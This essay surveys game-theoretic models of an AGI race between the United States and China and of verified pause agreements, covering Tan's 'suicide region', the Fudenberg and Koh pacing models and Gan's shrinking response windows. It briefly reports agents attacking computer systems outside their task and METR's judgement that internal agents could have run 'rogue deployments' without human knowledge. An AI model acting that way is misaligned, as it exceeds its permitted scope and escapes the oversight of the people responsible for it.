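Repetition normally helps restraint, but in Root's model it makes competition between the United States and China worse. This is plausible if each round gives the rival another chance to obtain a "wonder weapon", which makes waiting more dangerous. Root uses the term for a destabilizing weapon that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Even before he adds such weapons to the model, each country's dominant policy is to sabotage the other. Root eventually finds that cooperation is possible in support of nonproliferation, a narrower goal than a general slowdown.

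A more pessimistic model concerns the last stage of a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two equal players, each of which can deploy AGI at any time. The first to deploy ends the game. Its system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If the system is safe, AGI is worth V in total, and the player that did not deploy gets a share s of it. If it is unsafe, both players suffer the same loss from ruin. Deployment costs I. The average payoffs are

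- (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)·ruin − I for the player that deploys
- sπV − (1 − π)·ruin for the other.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better if V exceeds I/[(1 − 2s)π], however large the loss from ruin. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)·ruin]/[(1 − s)π]. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player there deploys first even though it expects to lose.

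With I = 1, π = 0.8, s = 0 and a ruin loss of 20, the two thresholds are 1.25 and 6.25. If the loss rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 26.25 and the first stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives if its rival also holds fire. The losses from war then fall only on a state that strikes, and the first threshold would also be 6.25.

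Concern about safety can speed up deployment. Suppose ruin is a loss of 20, and a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then reduces the player's expected loss from ruin by 2. This exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the player would rather deploy first than second even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

These results depend on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. At V = 3, inside the suicide region, a player that deploys first gets −2.6 on average, and one whose rival deploys first gets −4. If both waited, each would get 0 for now, and π would keep rising. Each player therefore does best to wait if it is sure that the other will too, as in a stag hunt. The model shows how mistrust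 can cause a disastrous race near the end, but it does not rule out that two governments could avoid one if each had reliable assurance that the other would wait.

Tan expects verification to help only while neither side is close to AGI. Once inspections reveal that one side is about to succeed, the other may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. He proposes that the winner share the prize. With the first set of numbers above, a 44% share for the loser would keep either player from deploying until AGI's expected benefit exceeded the expected harm to both. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share. A promise to share is credible only if the loser can still enforce it, and the lack of any way to do so drives the race in Tan's model.

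### Near and distant prizes

The idea that reciprocity depends on the distance to the prize predates the current rivalry over AGI. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a many-step race toward what they call AI supremacy. Safe development is slower and costs more. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast in their main examples but may cause a setback that wipes out the player's earnings. Each step brings a modest benefit, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. Successful strategies spread by imitation in a simulated population of 100 players.

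When supremacy is near, players that always ignore safety come to dominate unless the risk of a setback is above about 78%. If the risk is between 33% and 78%, they dominate even though everyone would do better if all developed safely. When supremacy is distant, safe strategies generally prevail, including the reciprocal strategy tit-for-tat.

A reciprocal player falls behind in the first round because its rival is already moving faster. It matches the rival's speed from then on but never catches up, so the rival wins the whole prize. In a race of 100 steps, that prize is worth 100 per step, compared with a shared benefit of 4. In a race of a million steps, it is worth only 0.01 per step, so losing it hardly matters. The smaller benefits collected along the way then matter most, and the reciprocal player has missed only one of them.

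States do not spread by imitation, so we can learn little from the percentages about the United States and China. But the mechanism is more general. Tit-for-tat deters defection by punishing it on the next move, which is too late if the defection has already decided who wins.

Han later co-authored an experiment that put real people in a similar race. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round:

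| Own choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100, or the two players split it if they were tied. But a player that won or tied could lose everything, with a probability equal to its share of unsafe choices times a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player that finished behind kept its earnings from the rounds.

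These rules make a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race, two players that always choose safely get 59 each. If one makes a single unsafe choice and the other never responds, the unsafe player wins and gets about 99 on average, even with a maximum risk of 90%.

Participants often chose unsafe development at every level of risk. The main preregistered comparison, between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. A later exploratory analysis found a stronger link to the rival's behavior. In the baseline case of the fullest statistical model, an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round raised the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development by about 80%.

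The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was only just significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for retaliation in kind than for a fear of falling behind. It also had a fixed prize and a private risk, so it did not test growing stakes or shared danger.

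In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models as players. They tested seven models and added races with three to five competitors. The models had no common strategy, and even those with similar overall rates of unsafe choices could respond quite differently to a rival's moves or to being behind. Before interpreting these results, the researchers checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions in the main test. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at keeping track of the race or calculating payoffs, and relabeling the possible answers could change their later choices. These exploratory results cover particular models and prompts, and they are a reason not to use simulated races between language models to forecast how governments would behave.

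### Whether the loser could still retaliate

All of these races have a finish line, but AI may not. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that very advanced AI might defeat a rival with only today's systems, but they doubt it would defeat one slightly behind. If progress is continuous, a decisive advantage might require a country to be at capability level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and such a lead is hard to build. The rival can steal the leading model. Leading AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level can stop the most capable state attackers. A rival could also sabotage data centers or attack them with missiles.

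Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI that rapidly improves itself could still give one side a large lead. They argue that such progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and then nobody would have a decisive advantage. This risk makes victory less attractive, but unlike theft or sabotage, it does not give the loser a way to punish a cheater.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with a payoff table. Racing alone was originally worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. The dangers of a race reduce the value of a mutual race to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the value of racing alone to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. Racing now does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing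 one, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race in a single round. The change matters more in a repeated game, because cheating on a restrained rival now gains nothing and even a small weight on the future deters it. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but they show how much the incentive to race depends on whether victory would be decisive.

A rival might also retaliate before the race is over. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that states could deter each other from seeking AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage any project that came close, an approach known as mutual assured AI malfunction. Such threats would restore punishment at the point where Tan's model removes it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this deterrence but expect it to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers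 advance without large, vulnerable data centers. If projects also became secure against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which could escalate to nuclear war. A government might also launch a strike because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system.

Other proposals aim to make a rival's lead less dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, whoever reaches AGI first, so that it could withstand a rival's success and still respond.

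How sure must a government be that its victim could respond? Suppose that the victim can still retaliate with probability r. If it can't, the cheat escapes punishment and also gains a prize W, measured in present value and on top of what continued restraint would have brought. Restraint then holds if

G + (1 − r)W ≤ r · δL/(1 − δ).

With G = 2, L = 2 and δ = 0.9, the discounted future loss is 18, and r must be at least (2 + W)/(18 + W).

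| Prize for a decisive win (W) | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 18 | 56% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

If the loser can certainly retaliate, r is 1 and the prize drops out of the condition. Growing stakes then matter only through G and L, as before. If there is any real chance of a decisive win, retaliation must become more certain as the prize grows for restraint to hold. At W = 1,000, a 2% chance of escaping punishment is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

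Nuclear weapons make conquest unlikely, as Fearon argued, but they do not by themselves bring r close to 1. A government that has lost an AI race could still threaten nuclear war to defend its territory, but the threat would hardly be credible over a broken cap on computing power or lost export markets. To punish such cheating, it would need lesser means that still worked after its rival had pulled ahead, such as trade restrictions, sabotage or an AI program of its own that it could quickly speed up.

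## Shared danger that grows with capability

In one-shot models such as Roussel and colleagues', restraint can fail when the value of winning rises and the harm from a catastrophe does not. But that harm may also grow as AI becomes more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was minimal, but he believes that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

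Amodei proposes slowing AI development so that work on preventing such harm can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two rival firms would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to.

### A race past a moving safety threshold

A firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness. It advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

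The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, λ, of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The hazard may jump at the threshold, and it stays level or rises as the frontier moves further past it. The hazard depends on how far the frontier is past the threshold, not on how fast the frontier is moving, so if the firms pause, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

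Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own capability raises its profit, and its rival's capability lowers it. Because the first effect (α) is larger than the second (β), both firms earn more when they advance together. With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and time in years, profits grow by about 22% a year if both race and about 11% if both advance at half speed.

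Fudenberg and Koh focus on two plans, which they call profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they start a little above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, but if they start far above it, they race. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides when to stop and wait.

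### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and that the hazard beyond it is constant. Let r be the discount rate, so that a payoff t years away keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of its value. Per unit of current profit, each firm's future is worth

- P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Growth in profits offsets part of the discount rate, and racing offsets more of it than pacing does. The hazard works like extra discounting, because a firm may not survive to collect its later profits. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

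λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the growth that two firms give up by pacing. With g = 0.5 and the numbers above, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the hazard has to be at least 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster per year. If α and β both double, to 0.6 and 0.2, the hazard has to be at least 0.2.

This condition does not depend on the level of profits. In the first example, profits under pacing double about every seven years, but firms that prefer pacing today will still prefer it when a hundred times as much is at stake. A disaster would destroy everything they expect to earn, and that loss grows as fast as the gain from racing. Restraint can therefore survive growing stakes if the danger grows too and both sides believe it does.

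Firms that face a hazard of 0.12 prefer pacing in the first example but racing in the second, where profits grow faster. If AI began to add to profits more quickly, the hazard would also have to rise for pacing to remain the better choice.

### Why firms that prefer pacing may still race

The inequality compares the outcome when both firms pace with the outcome when both race, but it does not determine which will happen. To work that out, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold. They find three ranges of hazard. The table uses α = 0.3, β = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.5.

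| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.86 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | Both |
| 0.12 | 2.50 | 2.38 | Both |
| 0.15 | 2.50 | 2.22 | Both |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Pacing only |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at (1 − g)(α − β), the same point where it becomes worth as much as racing, because the rival responds at once. A firm that speeds up from a tie gets no lead and ends up in a mutual race, so it gains nothing by speeding up if mutual racing is worth less than pacing.

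Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 here. A leader that slows down alone gives up its own growth, α, but is still hurt by its rival's growth, so it needs a greater hazard to justify slowing than two firms that slow together. When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.15, the firms face the same problem as in a stag hunt, since both would rather pace together but neither can bring that about alone.

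Suppose the hazard is 0.12 and a firm at the threshold has a lead its rival could close in a year. Racing on is worth 2.38 to the leader. Slowing is worth 2.40 if the rival catches up and then paces too, but 2.32 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. The benefit of slowing is small, and at this hazard a leader would not give up a lead that its rival would need more than about 15 months to close.

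A late start also makes pacing less likely. If two tied firms are already above the threshold, they remain in danger during a pause and their profits don't grow. At a hazard of 0.2, they will pause only if the threshold can rise to their level within about eleven months, and at 0.12, only if it can do so in less than three. If the wait would be longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

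### Safety progress, patience and the risk of disaster

Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms give up less growth by following the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one cutoff falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the other from 0.15 to 0.06. A higher hazard also favors pacing.

Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but it favors pacing when the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because the worst danger then lies in the future. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, and a race adds one unit of distance every two years. With r = 0.5, pacing is an equilibrium if each unit adds at least 0.095 to the hazard. If firms are more patient, with r = 0.3, an increase of 0.053 per unit is enough. Firms can therefore hold back from a race that is almost safe at first, if they care enough about the later danger.

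Threats based on past conduct, such as grim trigger, cannot produce restraint when the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough. In that case, every perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is a permanent race. The example in the table meets this condition, so no threat could produce restraint at a hazard below 0.1.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every perfect equilibrium. A firm can always secure some minimum value, either by racing or by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Play that is too dangerous would leave the firms with less than this minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The bound requires r to be above α and g to be above one half, so it does not apply if safety research advances slowly.

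### Hidden capabilities

These results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability at all times. In another version of the model, a firm's new systems stay hidden from its rival for a lag of L years, until the firm deploys them. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. It keeps that lead for good, because both then race at the same speed.

With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

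1/c − e^(−cL) · (1/c − R), where c = r − α + gβ + λ.

The value of cheating equals R, the value of a mutual race, when L = 0. As L grows, it rises towards 1/c, which is what a firm would get if its rival never found out. Pacing is stable as long as cheating is worth no more than P. The next table gives the longest lag that meets this condition in the same example.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
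|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 7 months |
| 0.12 | 15 months |
| 0.13 | 27 months |
| 0.14 | 47 months |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.15 or higher, a firm would stay on the threshold even if nobody could observe its behavior, because it fears the danger itself. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag and hazard, in the weaker sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. When the firms are tied, one that slows down gives up profit without reducing the risk, since its rival still sets the frontier.

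Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. Each company could redact information about itself and could have withdrawn without announcing it. Those terms would be too weak to police a pacing agreement, and rival states would find such access even harder to arrange.

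METR's findings also cast doubt on the model's assumption that a system poses no risk until a firm deploys it. METR judged that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. If secret development is itself dangerous, cheating is less attractive than the table implies.

### From firms to governments

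The players in the model are firms that care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and note that pacing would be easier if the players counted the wider harm to society. A government would presumably count some of it, since a disaster would kill or impoverish its own citizens.

Governments may also be fiercer rivals than firms. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.25 while α stays at 0.3, the hazard above which both sides prefer pacing falls from 0.10 to 0.025, because mutual racing brings them little. But racing remains an equilibrium up to 0.15, so they could race against both their preferences over a much wider range of hazards. The model also leaves out decisive advantage, since a lead raises the leader's profit but never stops the other side from developing AI or catching up.

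The assumption that safety progress comes from outside matters more. In practice, developers decide how much to spend on safety, and competition affects that decision. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Larger stakes can therefore increase the danger without producing restraint. A more hopeful result from the same work, reported in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a firm that can credibly commit to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down too.

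Safety progress may also depend on how capable AI already is. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He expects an extra year or two to be far more useful now. If he is right, g was low in the past and is higher today, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this knowledge makes cooperation much more likely to succeed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier study by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten had to contribute enough to a common effort to avert a large loss. When the players knew that the target was 150, 80% of the groups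 reached it. When they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, 40% did, and when the range was 140 to 160, none did.

*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* notes that uncertainty about the threshold can turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A player who knows the threshold can see that its own contribution may be decisive, but without that knowledge it can expect only to shift the odds a little.

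Better information may come too late to help. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round version in groups of six. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning accurate to within 10% of the threshold increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, and one accurate to within 30% did not have this effect. Two governments should coordinate more easily than six or ten strangers, but nobody can yet locate the danger from AI with anything like that precision.

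The two governments may also disagree about how large the danger is. As in the one-shot games, one unworried government can then start a race, at least if neither is ahead.

Doubt about the rival can have the same effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing AI can never restart, and each firm suspects the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

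Many people who build AI take the danger seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to slow down if necessary. The Trump administration's answer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government could say this because it thought the danger was small, or because it was in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. If the Chinese government reasons the same way about the United States, both could keep racing at a level of danger that each would prefer to avoid.

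## Monitoring and the shrinking time to respond to cheating

Two governments that fear the same danger may still suspect each other of racing in secret, and evidence of cheating helps only if it arrives in time to act on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the delay before a rival notices cheating is fixed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that the longest delay a government can tolerate shrinks during a pause, even if both sides comply.

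### Why a paused leader stays ahead longer than its lead

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fraction δ_d of the capability gap each month (the subscript distinguishes this rate from the discount factor). If the leader halts when the gap is D, the follower draws level after

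T* = ln(1 + u) / δ_d months, where u = δ_d·D / a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so near the end the follower has to rely on its own research.

The raw lead, D/(a + δ_d·D), is the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept its initial speed. The actual catch-up time is the raw lead multiplied by (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u, which is always above 1 and rises with u.

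Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes the remaining gap at a rate of 13.2% a month. The follower initially gains 16.6 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But as the gap shrinks, diffusion adds less. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind and gaining only 7.5 points a month, and because it keeps slowing, it needs another six months to catch up.

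These figures fit AI Futures Project's estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The project argues that catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models. Both estimates are judgments. Gan uses them to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion, which is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. The main version of the model, in which research also speeds up over time, uses a six-month lead and a share of 81%.

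### How a frozen gap hides a shrinking window

In a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast. The follower's research capacity therefore doubles every year. If it starts cheating in month 24, it has the same gap to close as in month 0 but four times the research capacity, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

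The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. A detection standard that is adequate at first can become useless as the catch-up time shrinks. Suppose inspectors promise to find any secret program within a year, and the follower starts one in month 12 and draws level 8.61 months later. Inspectors who find the program after ten months have met their standard, but the follower has already caught up.

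The capability level at which a pause begins also matters. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. Progress also accelerates in Gan's model. At full speed, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, and the second half of that distance takes about three months.

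### How much monitoring deterrence requires

Gan combines this window with a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances:

| | Other pauses | Other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Advance** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To get these payoffs, Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to control over advanced AI. The countries share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint, for example, is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation G of 0.7 and a cooperation surplus L of 1.5.

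Before choosing, the countries agree on a monitoring intensity m, the average number of findings per month that monitors would make against a cheat. If a finding arrives within the response window, w, the victim restarts its program and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a mutual race. If none arrives in time, the cheat gets 3.2. The chance of no timely finding is e^(−mw), so compliance pays if

3.2·e^(−mw) + 1.0·(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

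Solving for m gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(1 + G/L) = ln(1 + 0.7/1.5) = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average. Such sparse monitoring is enough because a cheat has a 32% chance of losing 2.2 and stands to gain only 0.7.

Each country will also monitor only if the cost is no more than its gain from cooperating. The cost is ηm, with η set at 27, and the gain is L = 1.5, so m can be at most L/η = 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least ξη/L = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

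| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of restraint after paying for it | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. In month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would then get only 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Even before month 18.9, restraint is only one possible outcome, because a mutual race is always an equilibrium too.

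In this model, restraint fails even though the payoffs never change. If they did change, their relative growth would matter, as in the earlier models. Raising all four payoffs by 20% with monitoring costs unchanged would lower the critical window to about 5.7 months and extend restraint to about month 24. Raising only the temptation payoff, from 0.7 to 1.0, would raise the critical window to 9.2 months and end restraint around month 10.

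### What moves the date

The next table shows how the last month of restraint responds to other changes.

| Change | Last month in which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
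| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion | Never holds |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a nine-month lead is decisive | 5.7 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost until the danger of a breakout ends at month 31.8. After that, a secret program could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule at the end of the 36-month pause. At the original monitoring cost, verified safety research by both sides would extend restraint to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable.

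A follower that matches the leader's computing power but is six months behind in capability needs only 4.4 months to catch up, because its research does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. But if monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, so even these rivals could begin a pause.

If two rivals are equally capable, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately. Restraint is then possible only if a small lead is harmless, so the result depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Unequal prospects also make restraint harder to sustain. If the leader expects 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and restraint ends in month 10.8.

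Gan's assumption about computing power may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If installed capacity grew at that rate, restraint would end at month 17.1 instead of 12.4 under Gan's formula for equal rivals with a decisive lead of 12 months. A pause might also discourage governments and companies from buying chips they could not fully use. An agreement could cap the stock of chips, and if computing power stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. Without such a cap, according to AI Futures Project, unused computing power could build up like "dry tinder" and allow a very fast advance once an agreement ended.

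### When deterrence leaves a large risk

Monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating would catch only about a third of cheats in time, because a breakout at that threshold still succeeds with probability e^(−ξ), or 68%. If both governments calculate as the model assumes, neither tries, so this does not matter. But a government that misjudged the odds, or cared more about winning than its rival believed, might cheat and would probably succeed.

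To hold a breakout's chance of success to 10%, m would have to be at least ln(10)/12 = 0.19 at the start of the pause. That would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. At the highest level of monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout still has a 51% chance of success.

The other weak point is the threat to restart racing. It is credible because a victim gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But racing also raises the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race were above 53% instead of 40%, and nothing else changed, a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating.

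Gan encounters this problem when using the risks from the model's own scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause has a 2.3% chance. At first the leader's threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Restraint is possible only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

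### Why the agreement does not unravel

Both governments can work out in advance that restraint will fail after month 18.9. In the all-or-nothing example with a growing temptation, knowing this kind of thing in advance made restraint fail from the first round. In Gan's game it does not, because the victim responds within the same review period by restarting its program. A government that considers cheating in month 12 faces that response even if both governments expect the agreement to fail before month 24.

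This protection is weaker than it looks, because Gan solves each review period separately and values mutual restraint at 2.5 every time, as if the pause would last to its planned end. Governments that expected a race after month 18.9 would presumably value compliance in month 12 below 2.5. If the expected collapse reduced that value to 2.3 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the critical window would rise to 10.9 months and restraint would fail around month 4. That earlier failure could in turn reduce the value of compliance in the first few months. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out repeated renewals, and suggests that they could make agreement easier by giving both sides more future cooperation to protect. This is plausible only if the governments expect to keep renewing.

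### How far to trust the dates

Gan had no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and also chose the monitoring cost of 27. If that cost were above 47, restraint would fail from the start. The model's dates are useful for comparing agreements, but they do not forecast how long a real pause would last. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, the model shows what negotiators would need to measure.

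Several assumptions about the window are also open to doubt. The main example fixes the leader's window for a breakout at 12 months, although the leader's computing power grows too. If that window shrinks as it does between equal rivals, restraint ends in month 12.4. Gan also assumes that the leader loses decisively once the follower catches up. But in the calibrated model, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower loses the benefit of diffusion once it is ahead and its own research is much slower. If only the final milestone matters, the follower's breakout is not decisive.

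The model assumes that monitors' findings are always correct, but real monitors make mistakes. If a compliant country faces a 10% chance of a false alarm that starts a race, compliance is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. Restraint then ends around month 8, provided a cheating country's prospects stay the same.

Real monitors might also miss a secret program. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the monitoring of AI chips into three tasks: controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the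 world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the data centers holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could probably find more.

If smaller sites become enough for a dangerous project, the cost of each finding will rise during the pause. Gan assumes this cost stays constant, so the window for agreement could close sooner than Gan's analysis implies.

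Successful chip tracking would have the opposite effect. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML supplies all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip printing, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a secret program would have to rely on chips hidden before the agreement began. Its computing power would then stay roughly constant. So would the response window, unless better algorithms let the program do more with the same chips.

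### Inspections that reveal too much

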